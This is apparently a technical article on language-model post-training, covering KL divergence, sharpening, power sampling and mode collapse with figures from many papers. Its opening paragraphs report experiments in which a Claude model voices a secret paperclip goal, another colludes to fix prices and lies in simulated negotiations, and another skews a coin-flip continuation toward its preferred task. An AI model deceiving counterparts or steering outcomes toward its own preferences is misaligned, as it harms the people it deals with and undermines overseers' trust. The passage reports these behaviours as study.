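Even if a persona affects decisions, its stated goals may be only part of the performance. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI, then answered the user's question normally. They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. The model more likely supplied a familiar line for an AI character with a secret. On this view, a persona is a way of speaking, and the goals it states are weak evidence of what the system will do.

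The opposing view is that the system's goals lie in the persona. To write convincingly as a character who wants something, a model has to work out what that character would do next. If its text controls software or makes business deals, the character's plans have real effects. Told to maximize profit in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. In the strongest form of this view, which Marks and colleagues call the "operating system" view, the network has no goals of its own and runs the character much as a computer runs a program.

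The network could also have goals outside the persona. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the Assistant is a mask that the network could drop to pursue its own goals. Marks and colleagues see some evidence against strong versions of this view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. It showed no sign of a consistent aim outside the conversation format.

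Another test is harder to reconcile with the view that the network plays the Assistant only during the Assistant's turn. In a user message, Marks and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a harmful request if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

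If we count only heads and tails, a shift from even odds to odds of 88 to 1 adds about 0.63 nats of divergence. That is a tenth of what the stock refusal sentence adds, but it is more direct evidence of whether the model favours certain outcomes. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into text by other speakers, and the shift doesn't show which.

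A "router" view lies between these positions. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to pick whichever character holds a user's attention. The choice of character would serve engagement even if none of the characters wanted it. In a similar example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or to switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. If both methods produced the same responses with the same probabilities, their KL divergence from the reference model would be identical, even though only the first involves a character who lies.

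## How much divergence comes from sharpening alone?

A policy can move far from its reference model without gaining any new habit, decision or persona. *Sharpening* raises the probability of outputs that were already likely and lowers the rest. Turning down a base model's sampling temperature sharpens it and can produce a divergence of tens or hundreds of nats without any reward or further training.

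### What a lower temperature costs

The sampler divides the model's scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. This has the same effect as raising every next-token probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, they become proportional to their squares, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The divergence from the original distribution is

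$$0.658\ln\frac{0.658}{0.5}+0.237\ln\frac{0.237}{0.3}+0.105\ln\frac{0.105}{0.2}\approx 0.057\text{ nats}$$

Over 500 independent choices like this one, the divergence totals about 28.5 nats. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Each choice then adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a total of about 347 nats over 500 choices.

By the best-of-n formula, 28.5 nats corresponds to choosing the best of at least 6.5 trillion drafts, and 347 nats to choosing the best of at least $10^{151}$, even though the example didn't involve scoring any drafts.

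In real text, the next token is nearly certain at most positions, so sharpening changes almost nothing there. If only one position in five offered the choice above, the totals would be 5.7 and 69 nats. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern for a form of sharpening that acts on whole responses. The sharpened distribution departs from the base model mainly at a sparse, clustered set of uncertain positions.

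Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though. If three tokens are equally likely, they stay equally likely at any temperature above zero, and the divergence is zero. What matters is how unequal the probabilities are. For an exponent $\alpha$ slightly above 1, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, derive the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

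The three-token example uses $\alpha = 2$, well outside the range where the approximation is reliable, but the approximation still gives 0.066 nats, compared with the exact value of 0.057. Because the variance differs between prompts, the same exponent may barely change the responses to one prompt but make the response to another nearly deterministic.

### Why sampling settings must match

Suppose a researcher samples a chat model at temperature 0.5 but calculates the reference model's probabilities at temperature 1. In the 500-choice example, the two models would appear to be 28.5 nats apart even if they were identical.

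Truncation causes a similar problem. Many samplers use a *top-p* rule, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least $p$ and drops the rest. With $p$ at 0.9, truncating only the policy adds at most $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105 nats, per token. Over 500 tokens, this can reach about 53 nats. Truncating only the reference is worse, because the divergence becomes infinite if the policy can produce a token that the reference excludes.

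A less obvious error is to sample text at a low temperature and then score it under both models at a temperature of 1. The average difference in log-probability is then no longer a KL divergence, and even its expected value can be negative. To compare the models as trained, a researcher should sample and score at a temperature of 1 without truncation. To compare them as people use them, they should sample and score with each model's actual settings and report those settings.

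Mismatched settings can also distort comparisons of accuracy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tested Llama models on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, Llama-3-70B scored 63.5% and its instruction-tuned version scored 75.9%. With more conservative sampling, at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, they scored 78.0% and 78.5%, so nearly all of the tuned model's advantage disappeared. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, the gap shrank only from 13.5 points to 9.

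Measuring a policy's KL divergence from the reference model at several reference temperatures can show how much of the divergence a temperature change could account for. If the policy were just the reference model at a temperature of 0.5, the divergence would fall to zero when the reference also used 0.5. For a real policy, the lowest divergence over all temperatures is the part that no single temperature explains.

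### How much tuning narrows the choices

Yang, Li and Holtzman's main measurements concern how many next tokens a model effectively chooses among. They define the *branching factor* as

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H(\pi)}{N}\right)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among $B$ tokens at every step would have the same entropy. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a branching factor of 2.8, which falls to 2.3 at a temperature of 0.5.

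The experiments compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The tasks were answering MMLU questions, writing on a topic without using banned words, writing news articles and short stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. Each model generated 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and the tuned models used the official chat template. Further tests on OLMo 2 and Qwen models, and on summarization and multilingual tasks, gave similar results.

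Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of a response, the difference could be about tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. The reduction was largest on random strings and smallest for OLMo 2. Tuning affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did, although the contribution of each training stage varied between models.

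The branching factor also tended to fall over the course of a response, in both base and tuned models. When Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text. Tuning lowers the overall level of the branching factor and makes the early fall steeper.

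Yang, Li and Holtzman then tested whether styled openings could narrow a base model's choices. They repeated Fei and colleagues' word-insertion experiment with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the small tuned model. Most of the inserted words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on MMLU. They infer that tuning steers a model onto low-entropy paths that the base model already contains, through words such as "Sure".

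This fits the earlier description of a base model as a mixture of document types. But some of the drop may come from the test's design, because the tuned model takes over at exactly the positions where the base model is least certain.

The branching factor measures entropy, so it doesn't convert directly into KL divergence. A tenfold fall in the branching factor lowers entropy by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats per token. If a base model spread its probability evenly over 12 tokens, any policy that chose among the same tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 would have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from it. With uneven probabilities, the divergence can be much smaller. In the three-token example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the entropy by 0.18 nats but adds only 0.057 nats of KL, because the policy also moves toward tokens that are likely under the reference model.

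Lowering the temperature raises the reference's probabilities to a power and rescales them. At any one position, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any distribution with the same entropy. A given fall in entropy therefore sets a minimum on the divergence, and a policy that narrows onto tokens that have low probability under the reference will exceed that minimum.

The difference in branching factor between base and tuned models also depends on the sampling settings. On the science and mathematics questions, with a temperature of 0.6 and five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28. The lower temperature probably removed much of the difference, but the worked examples may also have reduced the base model's branching factor.

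### Why sharpening can improve answers

In practice, sharpening often raises accuracy, even though the temperature setting contains no information about which answers are right. Suppose a base model can solve a problem but has a 0.2% chance, at each of 400 tokens, of making a slip that ruins the answer. It is right only 45% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a slip falls to about four in a million per token, and the model is right 99.8% of the time. The sharpened model's KL divergence from the base model is about 0.79 nats, nearly all of which is outcome KL, although no reward was used to identify correct answers.

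Sharpening alone can raise accuracy substantially. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy from 39.0% to 63.1%. The data processing inequality and the convexity of KL imply that this gain required an average divergence of at least 0.12 nats per problem. The instruction-tuned version gained much less, from 73.1% to 75.4%, probably because tuning had already sharpened it.

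Sharpening can also help when the model is often wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the right answer to 73%. But if one wrong answer has 40%, the right answer 20% and four other wrong answers 10% each, the same operation lowers the right answer to 17%. Whether sharpening improves or reduces accuracy depends on how often the model's most likely answers are right.

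### Sharpening whole responses

A lower temperature sharpens each next-token choice regardless of what follows. Suppose a response can begin with A (probability 0.4), which leads to a single continuation, or B (probability 0.6), which leads to three equally likely ones. The response that begins with A is the most likely of the four, at 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and renormalizes, which lowers that response's probability to 0.31 because B is the likelier first token. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole responses instead raises it to 0.57.

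Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the second approach, called *power sampling*. The target is a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$, usually with $\alpha=4$. Nobody can calculate it directly, since the rescaling would require a sum over every possible response. Their program instead builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything from there on, and uses the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. They compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems:

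| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
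| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, a low temperature alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B two-thirds of the gain from GRPO, and power sampling gave it most of the rest. The Phi results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Karan and Du found that GRPO's responses clustered where the base model's likelihood was highest. Sharpening could therefore account for some of the divergence that reinforcement learning produces.

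Power sampling needed almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version that cuts latency more than tenfold with similar accuracy.

Whole-response sharpening has an exact link to reward. Talwar and colleagues set the reward to $\beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that a response scores higher the likelier it is under the reference. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

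$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Power sampling is therefore equivalent to selection for likelihood. It improves correctness only as far as likelihood and correctness go together.

They also doubt that existing samplers reach their target. In one sampler, the number of effectively distinct drafts fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. A much simpler procedure, which kept the most likely partial drafts every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the sampler.

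When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely, the instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 78.4%, but the base model collapsed into overly short answers. Shorter responses tend to have higher probability because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, so matching the power distribution more closely favors them whether or not they are complete.

Yang, Sun and Ma found another failure when they combined sharpening with a majority vote. They drew eight drafts per problem and weighted each vote as a power distribution with $\alpha=4$ would. Scores were lower than with an equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a Nemotron model on olympiad-style mathematics. A single unweighted draft from that model scored 21.5%.

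They attribute the drop to how probability is spread over solutions. The most likely response may be wrong even when several moderately likely solutions together make the right answer more probable. Sharpening then favors the wrong response. In the setting they examined most closely, the typical probability of a correct response rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the right answer went from 13.2 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7.2 points behind it.

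### Training on confidence without correct answers

Training can sharpen a model too. Peng, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed versions trained by GRPO and another method on 60,000 labelled examples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) grouped answers by meaning and trained the model to be more consistent across groups. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%, again without using correct answers in training.

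Sharpening may need very little training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps. The 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained in-house on data with test material removed, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

Better reasoning may not account for all of these gains. Some of the largest improvements in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) came from Qwen mathematics models that started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions. Learning to present answers properly could raise such scores substantially. Raising entropy can also improve scores. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an earlier result in which an entropy term, with no outcome reward, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's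 MATH500 score by 27.4%. A gain after entropy minimization therefore doesn't prove that sharpening caused it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that results from rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. If the majority answer stays the same during training, the policy ends up always giving it, and the responses that contain it keep their relative odds. If that answer began with 40% of the probability, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is only $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats. Greedy decoding is just as consistent in its answers, but it also fixes every word along the way, which made its divergence 347 nats in the earlier example.

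In practice, the gains didn't last. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on its own majority answers, which at first worked as well as training on correct answers. Then the model's answers kept agreeing more with each other while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a model can predict repeated text confidently.

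They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. When they trained on six problems where the favored answer was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Sharpening learned on one problem can carry over to another, where its effect depends on whether the model's confidence favors the right answer.

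## Why do post-trained models lose variety?

A post-trained model asked for a short story ten times may write nearly the same story each time. This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response when many would serve. Selecting for good outcomes can cause it, because a policy that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers to give. Narrow training data, a slight bias in the reward, or the way training updates the model can also cause it, and these may not improve outcomes.

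### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that its answers to some open questions hardly varied. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Most of those outputs came from earlier post-trained models, and few or none came from base models. OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, but that emerged only after a widely read forum post had blamed RLHF and many readers had accepted the explanation.

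This method keeps only the outputs with the top rating. If raters would score 97 and 42 equally, this selection doesn't change the odds between them. The preference for 97 could have come from the models that wrote the outputs, the demonstrations or the fine-tuning itself, and outside researchers didn't have the data to find out.

A later forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models. The post argued that RLHF should limit collapse because its KL penalty keeps the policy's entropy close to the base model's. But the penalty is a weak protection against collapse on a single choice. If a model that picks all 101 integers equally often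 switched to always answering 97, its KL divergence from the original would be only $\ln 101$, or 4.6 nats.

The post also acknowledged counterevidence, including OpenAI's report that GPT-4's answers had lower entropy and were less well calibrated after RLHF. One commenter found text-davinci-003 strikingly narrow at poetry, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and form. The commenter suspected that token-level entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can vary its wording and still produce the same kind of text every time.

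### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

OpenAI's models were hard to study because outsiders couldn't see the training data or the intermediate stages. The developers of Olmo 3 released both. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, which belong to three lines descended from one base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and RLVR.
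- **Instruct** started from Think's SFT model and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning text. It then went through DPO and RLVR as well.
- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues removed any reasoning text and measured the variety of the remaining text in four ways. The first measure counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. The second converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between vectors. The third checks whether responses imply or contradict one another, and the fourth estimates how many effectively different responses there are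 among the 16.

The changes in variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's, were as follows:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost the most variety during SFT, which trains the model to imitate examples and never compares the outcomes of its own responses. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the data. Two teachers with related training histories cover a small range of possible answers, and a model that imitates them well will cover the same small range. Instruct's SFT stage, which used wider sources, recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think's had removed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT retrained a model that had already lost variety, while Think's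 started from the base model.

The 93% for RL-Zero is limited evidence that selecting for outcomes does little harm to variety, because these models had hardly changed on some outcomes. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%. An RL-Zero model trained on code is a better example. Its success rate on HumanEval programming problems rose from below 20% to about 66%, and its responses were slightly more varied in meaning than the base model's.

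Think might also have become less varied because it reasons before answering. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and variety stayed low. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that changing the format can't undo it. Their scores for summaries of Reddit posts fit that conclusion less well, because variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may have been errors.

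Other models lose variety at other stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After post-training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to a question fell into a single cluster of meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

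A model can also lose variety when its training data is varied. Recent models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) searched the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data for 11 unusual words typical of the Elias stories. Only about 3,053 stories, or 3.8%, contained any of these words, but they had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. Imitating the most common pattern in the data can't explain that influence.

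### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. Perfect selection for correctness would discard the wrong answers and keep A and B in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The divergence from the base model would be $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, all of it outcome KL. A policy that always used method A would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats. The additional 0.29 nats come from dropping method B, which selection for correctness doesn't require.

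Karouzos and colleagues looked for this difference on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. If removing errors explained the whole loss of variety, the correct responses would be as varied after training as before. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as a required format, 83.4% of the loss remained among correct responses. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and less than 10% on HumanEval.

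These percentages are uncertain, partly because the paper doesn't specify which models they cover. Its scores for the final Think and Instruct models imply different figures, 91–95% on IFEval and 62–65% on MBPP. The comparison also includes only problems that a model solved at least twice, so the base model's average comes from fewer and probably easier problems. In both sets of figures, though, much more of the loss remains among correct answers on IFEval than on MBPP.

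The difference between tasks makes sense. A response about almost anything can satisfy a formatting instruction, so a checker for that instruction doesn't reward narrower content. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety consisted of programs that didn't work, and selecting for working programs would remove that variety.

Even when variety falls among correct answers, training could still be selecting for a quality the checker doesn't measure. In creative writing, both final models lost 63% of their variety of meaning, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. If training selected for the qualities the judge preferred, some of the lost variety probably came from worse stories. But the win rate doesn't show that the stories had to become so similar to improve.

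### What a KL-penalized objective asks for

Even perfect training can produce a narrow policy if the objective calls for one. The first section gave the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, which is the reference reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity behind this result. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\pi^*-r/\beta+\log Z$. Substituting this into the KL penalty turns the objective into

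$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this means for variety. For any two responses, $Z$ cancels and leaves

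$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep their reference odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. For example, if one correct answer is 15 times rarer than another under the reference model, it stays 15 times rarer. If the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ magnifies the difference. With $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$.

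A model can lose most of its variety for a tiny gain in reward. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81. At $\beta=0.001$, the best policy favors the second by about 22,000 to 1, compared with only 1.1 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. At the lower $\beta$, the policy almost never produces the first response, yet its average reward rises only from 0.805 to 0.810. This shift is formally outcome selection, since it results entirely from the difference in reward, but a gap of 0.01 could easily be an error in the reward model.

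A systematic error would do more damage. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model finds likely, even between responses that are equally correct. Collecting more of their judgments doesn't remove this *typicality bias*. If the bias adds $a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to the reward, the best policy becomes

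$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This sharpens the distribution over whole responses, as in the previous section, and also selects for the rest of the reward. When $a$ equals $\beta$, the reference probabilities are squared. A preference for familiar responses can therefore sharpen a policy even though no one intended to reward confidence.

### When training narrows more than the objective requires

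GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. Equal rewards should preserve the base model's original odds, so the objective alone explains this result only if the base model's preference was already overwhelming.

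Another experiment used a modified reward that makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely under the best policy. Many of these runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. Models with and without the collapse could earn nearly full reward, so the collapse wasn't necessary to earn it.

Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty, so their objective constrains variety even less. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with a right-or-wrong reward, infinitely many policies achieve the maximum, because any mixture of right answers earns full reward. A KL penalty that shrinks toward zero selects one of them, the base model with its wrong answers removed. Without the penalty, the result depends on how training moves the probabilities.

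Those movements can favor the common answer. The earlier model uses method A 30% of the time and method B 10%. Suppose each kind of answer has one adjustable score. Plain gradient ascent raises the score of a right answer by its probability times the difference between its reward, 1, and the average reward, 0.4. That is $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ for A and $0.1\times0.6=0.06$ for B. One step of size 1 raises the odds of A over B from 3 to about 3.4, although both methods earn the same reward. Training reinforces A more often because the model produces it more often, so the gap keeps growing as long as some answers are wrong.

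*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse. On this account, a KL penalty counteracts the pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it, so that outcomes don't become more likely just because they are already common.

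Training on problems the model can already solve seems to add to the loss of variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looks at pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is right. RLVR often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Training usually samples few responses per problem, so even one success suggests that a large batch would almost certainly contain a right answer. Further updates on that problem then do little for pass@k and concentrate the policy on solutions it already favors. When training still selected for correct answers but used only problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

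Preference training can even make a model's outputs useless. *ECHO* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four driving decisions, using an extension of pairwise preference training. On 600 new lists, the model identified the best option 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating "textt", a token the base model had given very low probability. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under the same kind of training. The objective rewarded the right order among listed responses but did little to control where the remaining probability went. A model that collapses this way is very far from its reference.

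Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning minimizes a divergence with the policy first, while SFT minimizes one with the target first. Lambert says the first tends to settle on one cluster of good responses, while the second tends to cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore proposes training that approximates the second. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast holds mainly for models too simple to match their target. A flexible model can match a varied target under either direction, and will match a narrow one just as well. The Olmo 3 results support part of their reply, since the largest single loss of variety came from SFT on examples from two teachers, even though SFT uses the direction that is supposed to preserve variety.

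### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that always gives one answer may still be able to give others on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses *default collapse* to mean that a model's responses concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one, and *steerability* to mean the ability to adopt another perspective when asked.

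They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For six pairs of opposing values, they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each side. They used SFT on all three models, and also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. As training continued, the models became less able to take the other side when told to. With RLHF and DPO, models trained with a weaker KL penalty lost more of this ability in the same number of steps.

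The developer asked for the new default, and training selected for it directly, but no training example penalized a model for following an instruction to take the other side. Dierking and colleagues found that models which failed to take the other side when instructed usually also failed to recognize which answer expressed it. They then trained the collapsed Llama models only to match answers to perspectives. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. The matching and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, a few updates restored the ability, so a collapsed default is poor evidence that a model has permanently lost its other responses or resists giving them.

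### Low token entropy and low variety of meaning

The commenter on the text-davinci experiments suspected that entropy could miss the kind of sameness people notice. If each response has one meaning $m$, the entropy of the text splits in the same way as KL divergence does:

$$H(\pi)=H(\pi_M)+\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_M}\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid x,m))\big]$$

The first term is the variety of meanings, and the second is the variety of wording for each meaning. A model that recommends one of eight novels with equal probability, with only the title changing, has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. A model that always recommends the same novel, in one of eight equally likely phrasings, has the same entropy but offers no choice of book.

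The Olmo 3 models moved toward the second case. On story prompts, the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetition within the base model's stories may explain part of its low wording score. GX-Chen and colleagues saw a smaller change of the same kind when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat requests with GRPO. Variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

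Token-level confidence often rises after tuning, as the measurements of branching factor showed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models, so their higher confidence was limited to the kind of text they would write themselves.

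Li, Shi and colleagues then adjusted the sampling settings until the two kinds of model used a similar variety of short word sequences, and drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence in an RLHF model's responses to a prompt still appeared in 60% of them. Long identical passages recurred in the same order, with more varied wording between them. They suggest that these passages act as an outline that helps the model write coherently at length. The repetition fits that idea, but a model that had memorized a few stock passages could also produce it.

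The gap between entropy and visible variety is widest in image generation. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn noise into a picture over many steps. A preset schedule fixes the amount of randomness in these steps, so training can't change their entropy. Yet after reinforcement learning, the models drew similar faces in similar poses for the same prompt, because training had changed where each step led.

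## How much of post-training divergence is style?

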